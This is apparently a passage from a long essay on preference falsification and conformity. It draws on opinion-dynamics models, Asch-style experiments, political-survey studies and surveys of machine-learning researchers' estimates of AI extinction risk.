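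If people behave like this, their hostility to a view is weaker evidence of what they believe than it appears. A machine learning researcher who privately worries about AI might mock a worried colleague to avoid seeming worried herself. Someone in a very worried group might accuse another member of complacency to hide private doubts. However, people who sincerely disagree can be just as hostile, and the model gives no way to distinguish sincere from insincere hostility by the hostility alone.

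### Coming to believe what others say

In Kuran's 1989 model, private preferences don't depend on what people say in public, but in his later book they do. Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?* quotes his claim that preference falsification "corrupts public discourse and, hence, human knowledge."

People learn most of what they know about public questions from each other. If everyone who sees a flaw in a policy is afraid to mention it, younger people grow up without hearing the objection and may never think of it themselves. Kuran applies this argument to communism, the Indian caste system and affirmative action in the United States.

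Once conformity pressure has shaped both private and public opinion so that they match, an anonymous survey would find no gap between them. This result would therefore show only that people aren't hiding their views now.

Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, have a model in which this happens. Opinions are numbers, so people can shade what they think without reversing it. Each person has a private opinion x and hears her contacts state opinions that average q. She dislikes misstating her own view and dislikes differing from her contacts, and both costs grow with the square of the distance. The statement that costs her least is

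s = (1 − δ)x + δq

where δ is the conformity weight. Someone with δ = 0 says exactly what she thinks, and someone with δ close to 1 mostly repeats what she hears.

Suppose a person privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and gives half weight to fitting in (δ = 0.5). She would say 11% among peers who say 2% (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2), and 35% among peers who say 50% (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50). The figures are invented, but they show how one person could give two very different answers that both sound honest.

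| What her peers say | δ = 0 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20% | 15.5% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 27.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

A listener who knew δ could calculate the speaker's private estimate. If she hears 11% from someone whose peers say 2%, and assumes that δ is 0.5, she gets (11 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 20%. Assuming 0.25 gives 14%, and assuming 0.75 gives 38%. The result depends heavily on δ, which listeners almost never know.

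The formula also averages percentage points, which may not be how people think about small probabilities. If the speaker instead gave the geometric mean of her own odds and the group's, she would say about 7% among the 2% group and 33% among the 50% group. Pressure from sceptical peers would then distort her answer more than the first calculation suggests.

Some people like to stand apart from their peers, and for them δ is negative. With δ = −0.5, the same person, whose private estimate is 20%, would say 1.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2 = 29% among peers who say 2%. An estimate far above everyone else's could therefore be an exaggeration rather than a private view stated despite pressure to conform.

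After each discussion, people revise their private opinions by averaging them with what their contacts said, without correcting for conformity. Suppose Asha privately thinks 20% and Bea thinks 2%, and each gives half weight to fitting in. They adjust to each other as they talk, and end up saying 14% and 8%. If each then averages her own private view with what the other said, Asha's private view moves to 14% and Bea's to 8%. After the next discussion they believe 12% and 10%, and eventually they both believe 11%. Had they been honest, they would both have reached 11% after one discussion. Conformity therefore delays their agreement but leaves no gap in the long run between what they say and what they think.

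If one person conforms more than the other, the estimate they agree on also changes. If Asha gives half weight to fitting in and Bea always says what she thinks, they end up at 8% instead of 11%. If they swap roles, they end up at 14%. Buechel and colleagues prove that a person's influence on the final opinion is proportional to her centrality in the network multiplied by 1 − δ, where δ is the weight she gives to fitting in, so Asha has half of Bea's influence in the first case. If people with unusual estimates shade them while people with the usual estimates speak freely, the group will settle closer to the usual view, and everyone will sincerely hold that opinion.

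Such shading can sometimes improve accuracy. If Asha's estimate rested on much weaker evidence than Bea's, 8% would probably be a better answer than 11%. Buechel and colleagues show that groups can become more accurate when the people who conform are those with more influence than their information warrants. But nothing in the model makes those people conform more than others.

### A gap that lasts

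The gap between private and voiced opinion closes in that model partly because nobody gets a new private opinion from anywhere else. In *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice*, Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which private opinions keep changing for unrelated reasons. Each person has a private view and a voiced view on a yes-or-no question. At each step, one randomly chosen person reconsiders her private view with probability α, and otherwise reconsiders her voiced view.

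An agent acts independently with probability p. In that case, she says what she privately thinks if she is reconsidering her voiced view, and tosses a coin if she is reconsidering her private view. If she does not act independently, she listens to a few randomly chosen neighbours, and her response depends on her situation.

- **Her voiced view matches her private one.** She changes what she says only if all of these neighbours disagree with her.
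- **Her voiced view differs from her private one.** She starts saying what she thinks if at least one of them already says it.
- **She is reconsidering her private view.** She adopts the neighbours' view if they are unanimous. In a second version of the model, she does this only if she is already voicing that view.

If people act independently often enough, opinion stays evenly split. Below a certain value of p, a majority forms, and it is always larger in public than in private. To see the size of the gap, suppose that in the first version people consult three neighbours at a time and reconsider their private and voiced views equally often, and that p is about 32%. Solving the equations for a large population in which everyone knows everyone gives these numbers for every 1,000 people.

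| | Privately agree with the majority | Privately disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice the majority view | 767 | 133 |
| Voice the other view | 36 | 64 |

About 80% of the population privately hold the majority view, but 90% appear to. Only 64 of the 197 people who privately disagree say so. The 36 people in the bottom left have changed their minds and now agree with the majority, but haven't yet said so.

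Kamińska and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. But people in the model form no beliefs about each other's private views. Anyone who took the voiced opinions at face value would also identify the majority correctly and misjudge only its size. The mistake could be much more serious in Kuran's ten-person society, where nine people seem to support the government but eight of them would desert it if enough others did.

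In the first version of the model, when people reconsider their private views more often relative to their voiced ones, the overall percentages stay the same but more individuals say something they don't believe. In the second version, the percentages change too. The gap between private and public opinion follows largely from the model's rules, because a person starts voicing her private view when just one neighbour supports it, but hides a view she has been voicing only when all her neighbours oppose it.

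Kamińska and colleagues also simulated the model on maps of the social links inside real organisations, including one with 3,862 people, but the opinions in those simulations were still artificial. They advise caution about their conclusions, which come from one class of models. They also leave out the news media, political parties and other outside influences, which could affect what people think, what they say, or both, and could push the two in different directions.

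## Experiments that compare private and public answers

In all of these models, the modeller chooses how much people care about fitting in. Experimenters can measure this, usually by asking two groups the same question and exposing only one group to an audience or to people who disagree with them.

### Asch's lines, and a Swiss replication

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each group contained only one real participant. The rest worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant spoke. His 123 participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of those trials. A 1996 meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

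Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people from the University of Bern campus. Six people sat in a row and answered in turn. The fifth was the real participant, and the other five were student assistants. The assistants gave the right answer on four of the ten trials, and on each of the other six they all gave the same wrong answer.

Almost no participant made a mistake when the assistants were right, but participants went along with them 33% of the time when the assistants unanimously gave a wrong answer. That rate ranged from 10% on one trial to 47% on another.

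Half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs everyone got for taking part. Their error rate was 25%. So a small payment led some people to say what they saw, which suggests they had known the right answer all along. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because a person who hears four others disagree with her may doubt what she saw.

Franzen and Mader then asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For each question, they randomly chose whether the assistants would all say yes or all say no.

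| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes after the group said yes | Said yes after the group said no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The federal government (power) | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions (power) | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association (power) | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens (liberties) | 81% | 33% |
| Companies (freedom) | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between the columns is 38 percentage points. Nobody answered these questions alone, so the experiment did not measure what people privately thought, but a simple assumption gives a rough idea. Suppose a share c of people repeat whatever the group says, and the rest say what they think. Let q be the share who privately agree. Then the share saying yes is c + (1 − c)q after a group that says yes and (1 − c)q after a group that says no, so the gap is c.

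For trade unions, c is 43% and q is 29/57, or about 51%, so a group that says yes raises apparent support from 51% to 72%, and one that says no lowers it to 29%. For the federal government, c is about 23% and q about 4%. A group that says yes raises apparent support from 4% to 27%, but one that says no lowers it by only a point, because hardly anyone has a different view to hide. On this assumption, conformity distorts apparent support most when the people who speak first hold a view that few others share.

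The participants were strangers to the assistants, and most had probably never thought hard about the employers' association. Friends might exert more pressure, or they might tolerate dissent better. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students followed a majority from their own group more than one from outside it, as Fazelpour and Steel's model assumes.

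Making answers anonymous doesn't remove conformity. According to Franzen and Mader, Richard Crutchfield ran a similar experiment in 1955 with anonymous answers. Among participants who answered on their own, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who first saw a group agree. Nobody could disapprove of them individually, so informational influence probably explains at least part of the difference. An anonymous survey that shows people the previous year's results before asking for their own estimate could have the same problem.

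### When accuracy pays

The experiment on stakes that Weatherall and O'Connor cite is *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996). According to Franzen and Mader, 90 people did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on the wrong answer. The task was either easy or hard, and some participants could win $20 by scoring in the top 12%.

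On the easy task without the prize, people conformed about as often as Asch's participants had. The prize cut that rate by about half, to 15%. On the hard task, the prize made people conform more.

Someone who can see the right answer loses money by repeating a wrong one, but someone who can't may do best by going along with the others, for the same reason that each of Zollman's three friends did better by adopting the majority view.

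The evidence that payment matters in this way isn't strong. The 90 participants were split across four conditions, leaving only 22 or 23 in each, and the results of other experiments conflict. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions and paid them up to $3 for a correct answer. Higher payments made people choose the popular answer more often. Fujita and Mori (2017) found that conformity disappeared when they paid people individually, but only ten people were in that condition.

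A contested estimate of AI risk resembles the hard task, since nobody can find the answer just by looking. It is less clear whether it resembles the version with the prize. The subject is extremely important, but a researcher who says 5% when she should have said 20% loses no money. If the importance of the question motivates her, she may follow the people she thinks know most, and her estimate will be sincere but not independent. If her own rewards motivate her, the only ones she will get soon are social.

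In all of these experiments except the trivia one, the researchers arranged for the majority to be wrong. Those experiments therefore measure how often people give up a right answer, but can't show how often following a real majority would have corrected a mistake.

### Students who think their names may appear

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured the gap between private and public answers more directly. He told some students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that their answers to an online survey would stay anonymous, and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers with their names attached. All the students rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed with statements about subjects such as Confederate statues, gender pronouns and reparations for slavery. Unlike in Asch's experiment, they didn't see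 anyone else's answers first, so they could not learn from the group.

In Braghieri's 2021 working paper, students who expected an audience gave answers that were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view considered acceptable on campus. For a statement whose answers had a standard deviation of 3 points, that would be about 0.7 points. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, and the gap between the two groups was 1.5 times as wide in private as in public.

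A listener who knew the size of such a shift could undo it, as with δ in Buechel and colleagues' formula. But information is lost when students shift by different amounts and a listener can't tell who has shifted more.

To estimate the loss, Braghieri measured how well answers predicted things about the students that he could check, such as their demographics and how they behaved when money was at stake. He used mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

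In an invented example, half of the students on a campus are liberal, and 80% of the liberals privately agree with a statement, compared with 20% of the others. Learning a student's private answer gives 0.28 bits of information about whether she is liberal. If one in five of the non-liberals who privately disagree says in public that she agrees, the share of non-liberals who say they agree rises from 20% to 36%.

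| | Private answers | Public answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a student who agrees is liberal | 80% | 69% |
| Chance that a student who disagrees is not liberal | 80% | 76% |
| Information about whether she is liberal | 0.28 bits | 0.15 bits |

Only 8% of all the students misstate their view, but the answers carry 46% less information, even for a listener who knows exactly how common misstatement is. Braghieri's real figure in the working paper was a loss of 25 to 50%. The published article also covers a second campus, at San Diego. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary for Braghieri's university, gives the article's figure as 30 to 50%.

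Braghieri also tested whether listeners correct for the distortion, as they do in Mohseni and Williams's model. For the working paper, he showed other students the public answers and paid them to predict the average private answer accurately. Their predictions were fairly accurate. But most of them didn't realize that political views mainly determined who shifted, and more expected large shifts from white students and from men than didn't. As a result, they thought that publicly agreeing with certain statements revealed much more about a student's politics than it did.

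According to Orlando, the students in the published version tended to take public answers as authentic unless the question drew attention to social image. The working paper's question did this, in effect, by mentioning that private answers existed. People seem able to correct for conformity, at least roughly, but often don't think to unless prompted. So the listeners in Mohseni and Williams's model correct better than people do, and those in Buechel and colleagues' model, who never correct, may be closer to how people behave in ordinary conversation.

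People also judge dissenters by their apparent reasons. In the experiments in *Justifying Dissent* (2023), liberals were more willing to post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police if it implied that they had first read credible scientific evidence. Readers also thought people who posted such tweets were less prejudiced. Similarly, a published survey on AI risk with a surprising result could give people something to cite, and they might begin to voice estimates they had held for years.

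### Psychology professors who keep quiet

Students in Braghieri's survey had to choose a number, but outside surveys people can also say nothing. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars to find out which research conclusions were taboo in their field. They chose ten of these conclusions and, in late 2021, emailed a survey about them to 4,603 professors at leading universities, of whom 470 answered at least some of the questions.

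The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in settings such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten conclusions. For nine of them, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to speak (correlations of 0.15 to 0.50). For the tenth, that universities discriminate against Black people, those who thought it was false were more reluctant.

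This pattern can mislead listeners even when nobody lies. Suppose 50 of 100 professors believe a conclusion, and 40% of the believers and 70% of the others are willing to speak. Listeners will hear from 20 believers and 35 non-believers, so believers will seem to make up only 36% of the field.

Professors with and without tenure were about equally reluctant, with average ratings of 40 and 41. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure doesn't protect people from what they fear most. On the same scale, worry averaged 64 for attacks on social media and 55 for ostracism by peers, but only 18 for losing their jobs.

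Few of the professors Clark and colleagues asked said they would ostracize a scholar who had proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for sex or race differences, and average support for doing so was 15. The professors may be misjudging one another, which would be pluralistic ignorance, or they may be right to worry, because a few hostile colleagues are enough to make someone's life unpleasant. Clark and colleagues say their data can't settle which.

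The survey measured how reluctant people said they were, and didn't compare their private and public answers. Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply. People who care about taboos may have been more likely to reply, and people with the most to hide less likely.

### Climate scientists and the "side of least drama"

The best-known claim that scientists understate a risk concerns the climate. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with what happened later. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Warming was near the top of the projected range. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea level rise.

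Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They trace it to the value scientists place on restraint and objectivity, which makes them suspicious of dramatic conclusions and leads them to demand more evidence for them. Attacks from outside also encourage this caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said afterwards that it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell."

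Another example is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The projection left out possible rapid changes in ice flow, although parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models predicted. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who wrote the sea level chapter told Brysse and colleagues that their judgment was the best possible at the time.

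These cases show that some forecasts were too low, but not that forecasters privately expected worse. A model that leaves out a process can give a low answer even if its makers report it honestly. The nearest thing to evidence about private estimates is one person's account of what other people thought. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report."

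The economist Ross Garnaut suggested that scientists don't want to stray too far from the average view in their field, an explanation closer to the models of conformity. Brysse and colleagues reject this as the cause of the bias towards low estimates, because a pull towards the average should move high and low estimates equally. Their objection holds if the average is about right. But if the accepted figure started out too low, the same pull would keep most estimates too low, even if scientists had no aversion to drama. In a group where the accepted estimate is high, conformity would raise the estimates people voice, while a taste for restraint would lower them.

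A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, is sceptical of the idea. According to the post, the ice sheet and ozone examples show that scientists prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning, and that they should attach clearer caveats to predictions that depend on other things, such as the weather. The post also argues that the idea is convenient, because anyone who likes a particular doomsday scenario can use it to dismiss the scientists who disagree. Either side in arguments about AI can use suspected conformity in the same way, unless someone has measured what the researchers privately think.

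### Ways to find out what people privately think

Anonymous surveys are the simplest method. They remove the audience, but people may not trust the promise of anonymity, especially in a small field where an employer, a job title and an age can identify someone. Clark and colleagues suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes. That might also help with low response rates, which can badly distort the result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and that 20% of the worried ones and 8% of the others respond. The survey will receive 60 worried answers and 56 others, so worried researchers will appear to be a majority. If worried people were less willing to respond than others, the survey would understate their share instead. Surveys of AI researchers could have either error.

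**List experiments** let people give an answer that nobody can trace to them. The researcher gives half of the participants four harmless statements, such as "I have worked outside a university", and asks how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, perhaps "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the first half report 2.1 true statements on average and the second half 2.3, about 20% of people agree with the sensitive one.

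A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 500 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error on that 20% is about 12 percentage points either way. If the same 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, it would be 2.5 points. A list experiment would need about 25 times as many people to match that, which is more than many research fields contain. It also estimates only the share of people above a cut-off, not each person's risk estimate. And anyone for whom all five statements are true reveals her view by answering "five".

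**Asking before discussion** means collecting written estimates before anyone speaks. If researchers also collect private estimates afterwards, they can separate how much the discussion changed people's minds from how much people misstated their views in public. For example, if a participant first writes 5%, says 20% in the meeting, and later writes 15% in private, the discussion moved her estimate by ten percentage points and she overstated her new view by five.

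The first estimate may not be independent, however, since she has probably been hearing her colleagues' views for years. A change of mind could also have more than one cause. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied 58 people's views on a local political issue. Franzen and Mader report that 38% changed their opinion after a 30-to-45-minute group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. The discussion put social pressure on people, but it may also have given them better arguments than the reading did.

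**Asking people to predict others' answers** is useful because a person can say "most of my colleagues privately think it's about 10%" without revealing her own estimate. But her prediction may mostly reflect her own view, or may repeat what she hears people say, as many students in Braghieri's published study seem to have done. If everyone hides the same opinion, they may all predict that nobody else holds it.

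Researchers' predictions of their colleagues' risk estimates are more useful alongside an anonymous survey of the same people. If their own estimates average 15% but they expect their colleagues to average 5%, they are misjudging one another, and some of them are probably keeping quiet. The gap need not come from fear of speaking up, because they may have heard more from the few colleagues who talk about the subject most.

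## Risk estimates in mainstream machine learning

Most machine learning researchers work in universities and companies, publish at a few large conferences, and have little to do with the smaller communities that study or campaign about catastrophic risk. To find out whether they have privately rated the risk higher than they said, one would ideally ask some of them anonymously and others under their own names, as Braghieri did with students' political views. No published study of AI risk seems to have done this. Evidence on private estimates comes from anonymous surveys, while evidence on voiced ones comes from letters, interviews and recollections, usually by different people.

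### Guessing what colleagues think

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They borrowed the design from the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field often reflects only "what most people think most people think."

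Respondents marked whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with about thirty statements. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The average guess below uses the midpoint of each range. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI (artificial general intelligence) undefined.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
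| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

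The average guess for the fourth statement was almost exactly right. It should have been well below the actual 36% if many researchers had been hiding a fear of catastrophe and their colleagues had taken their silence to mean they weren't worried. Researchers were less accurate about their colleagues' other views. They badly misjudged opinion on scaling and underestimated how many people expected AI to transform society.

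The average guess could still hide large individual mistakes. For example, 41% of respondents thought governments should regulate NLP, and the average guess was close to that, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. Researchers may also have known that some colleagues kept quiet and allowed for that in their guesses. So the match is stronger evidence against pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge each other's views, than against reluctance to speak.

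Guesses also drift towards 50% when people are unsure. Respondents guessed 47% agreement both for the scaling claim and for the claim that text-only tests can measure language understanding, which only 36% accepted. By that pattern, the guess for the catastrophe statement should have been in the forties, so 37% is slightly low, as we would expect if people were hiding concern. But 37% agreed with a complaint about research on model architectures, and the average guess was 38%, so the pattern is too inconsistent to support that inference.

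The same survey may have picked up a hidden opinion on another subject. Two thirds of respondents agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, but on average they guessed that only 48% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak up in public. On the other hand, respondents underestimated by more than 15 points how many colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, which Michael and colleagues take to suggest that pessimists get more than their share of attention. If public discussion in 2022 distorted the field's picture of itself, the distortion was not only toward optimism.

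The 36% figure has several limitations. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, and they were about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the membership of the field's main association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version, so the figure probably understates how many were seriously concerned. "Plausible" could also mean a 1% chance to one person and 20% to another.

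Michael and colleagues also warn that people may answer partly to signal which group they side with. Someone might tick "agree" because she identifies with the people who usually say such things, or "disagree" because she dislikes them. Anonymity doesn't remove this motive, since she can want to side with her group even when nobody will see her answer.

### Anonymous estimates of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking them for numerical probabilities. The questions were nearly identical each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the latest and largest of the three surveys. That survey collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues.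 About 15% of those contacted took part. A journal has since published the study, but the answers date from 2023.

Grace and colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in several ways, and the wording made a difference.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
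| AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, with human inability to control advanced AI as the cause | 10% | 19% |

The last event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different respondents got different versions of the question, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The mention of losing control probably made the outcome easier to imagine by bringing a particular scenario to mind. A researcher's "private estimate" in these surveys can therefore move by several percentage points with the phrasing of the question, so a gap of that size between private and public answers would be hard to interpret, even if somebody measured it.

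Wording affected dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave full automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2116, although the two descriptions sound similar.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, in the NLP survey, 23% of respondents thought both that their field's future impact would be good and that AI could plausibly cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe.

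Critics doubt that the answers mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and includes the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Someone who had never thought about the subject might write 5% because 0% seems arrogant, so the median may partly reflect a wish not to seem dismissive.

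Non-response could matter more. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as others, they would make up one third of the field, not half. If they were half as likely, they would make up two thirds. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but they could compare only observable traits, not opinions about extinction.

Other surveys have given broadly similar answers. A 2019 survey of people who had taken part in 2016, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found them optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, with a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 that fewer than 5,000 people would survive. In *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), AI Impacts questions who counted as an expert in the tournament,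 because the organisers had invited one of its researchers, Zach Stein-Perlman, as an AI expert, and he wasn't one.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and how they reacted to arguments for and against it. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

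That last finding could mean that researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that worried researchers are more likely to read about the subject. Either way, the least concerned experts seem sincere, since they could hardly be hiding that they were convinced by arguments they had never heard. Past silence could still help explain their unfamiliarity. Kuran argued that when people don't dare to voice an objection, others grow up without hearing it. If worried researchers had kept quiet for years, we would expect their colleagues not to know the arguments.

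The estimates that people give publicly under their own names differ considerably from the anonymous ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and for Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Someone who followed only famous people would see the extreme estimates and rarely the 5% that is typical of the surveys. This could happen even if nobody were afraid to share an estimate. A researcher who thinks there is a small chance of disaster and a large chance of great benefits may have little reason to bring up the risk, and journalists have little reason to interview her.

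### What researchers have said about keeping quiet

Some well-known researchers have described what held them or their colleagues back from voicing concerns about AI. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could voice his, according to ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. He said at the time that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how it affected Google. He also told journalists that until recently he had thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, but that he no longer thought so. The restraint he described came from having an employer with something at stake, and he didn't say that his colleagues would have looked down on him.

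Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work and that the subject was emotionally hard for people inside the field. That difficulty would give researchers a reason to avoid thinking about the danger, which would keep their private estimates low too, and an anonymous survey wouldn't detect the effect.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, complained of a kind of denialism among AI researchers, some of whom had started to deny that their field could ever achieve its long-term goals. If he is right, they may have been protecting their field's reputation. But he was inferring their motives from their public arguments, and some of those researchers surely meant what they said.

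The most direct claim of a gap between private and public opinion came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He told The New York Times, for its article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many would express such concerns in private. His description closely fits pluralistic ignorance. However, his account is second-hand, and he had an interest in the claim because he was promoting a statement meant to encourage those people to voice their concerns publicly.

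### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the Center wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took them seriously.

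Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing something. Each person must also know that the others know it, know that the others know this, and so on. If forty researchers in a department each worry in secret, a private survey could tell each of them about the other thirty-nine. They still might not speak if each received the result alone and couldn't tell whether anyone else had seen it. Listing their names on a public page solves this problem because each researcher can tell that the others can see it too.

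Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the open letter warning of a "risk of extinction" from AI. Hundreds of business leaders and academics signed in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), two months after another open letter had called for a pause in AI development. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company in London and also signed, told ABC News it was now common knowledge that people working on the technology take the threat seriously.

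We can infer little about anyone's estimate from the wording, since a person could honestly sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Some newspapers also suspected the company leaders of seeking publicity or favourable regulation. The list does show that these people were willing to be associated with the word "extinction" in front of their peers.

Mohseni and Williams's condition for speaking against one's neighbours suggests how much that could change. A researcher who is 80% sure that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority needs a truth weight above 0.57 to say so if one in ten of her colleagues openly does. If 36% did, matching the share who accepted the catastrophe statement in the NLP survey, she would need a weight above only 0.32, and if half did, any weight above zero would be enough. Likewise, in a laboratory where nine in ten people affirm the claim,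 a sceptic who gives it a 20% chance needs a truth weight above 0.57 to deny it.

When a junior researcher decides whether to voice a risk estimate, the colleagues who matter are the ones whose approval she wants. She may never meet Hinton, and the silence of the people she eats lunch with could matter more to her than his signature. The names further down a list of signatories are more useful to her, because she might know one of them. A threshold cascade could also start with those names, if one starts at all.

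### Contracts and the staff letter of 2026

Some of the people who know most about advanced AI have had a legal reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

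A contract of this kind isn't conformity pressure in the strict sense, since the penalty came from an employer and didn't depend on what colleagues thought. It also covered only criticism of one company, so a former employee could presumably have stated a p(doom) at a conference. But she would have found it hard to explain her estimate if the reasons involved her old workplace. Outsiders would have heard less of the private evidence that OpenAI's staff had, and almost none of them would have known to allow for the missing evidence.

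In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns about risk. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

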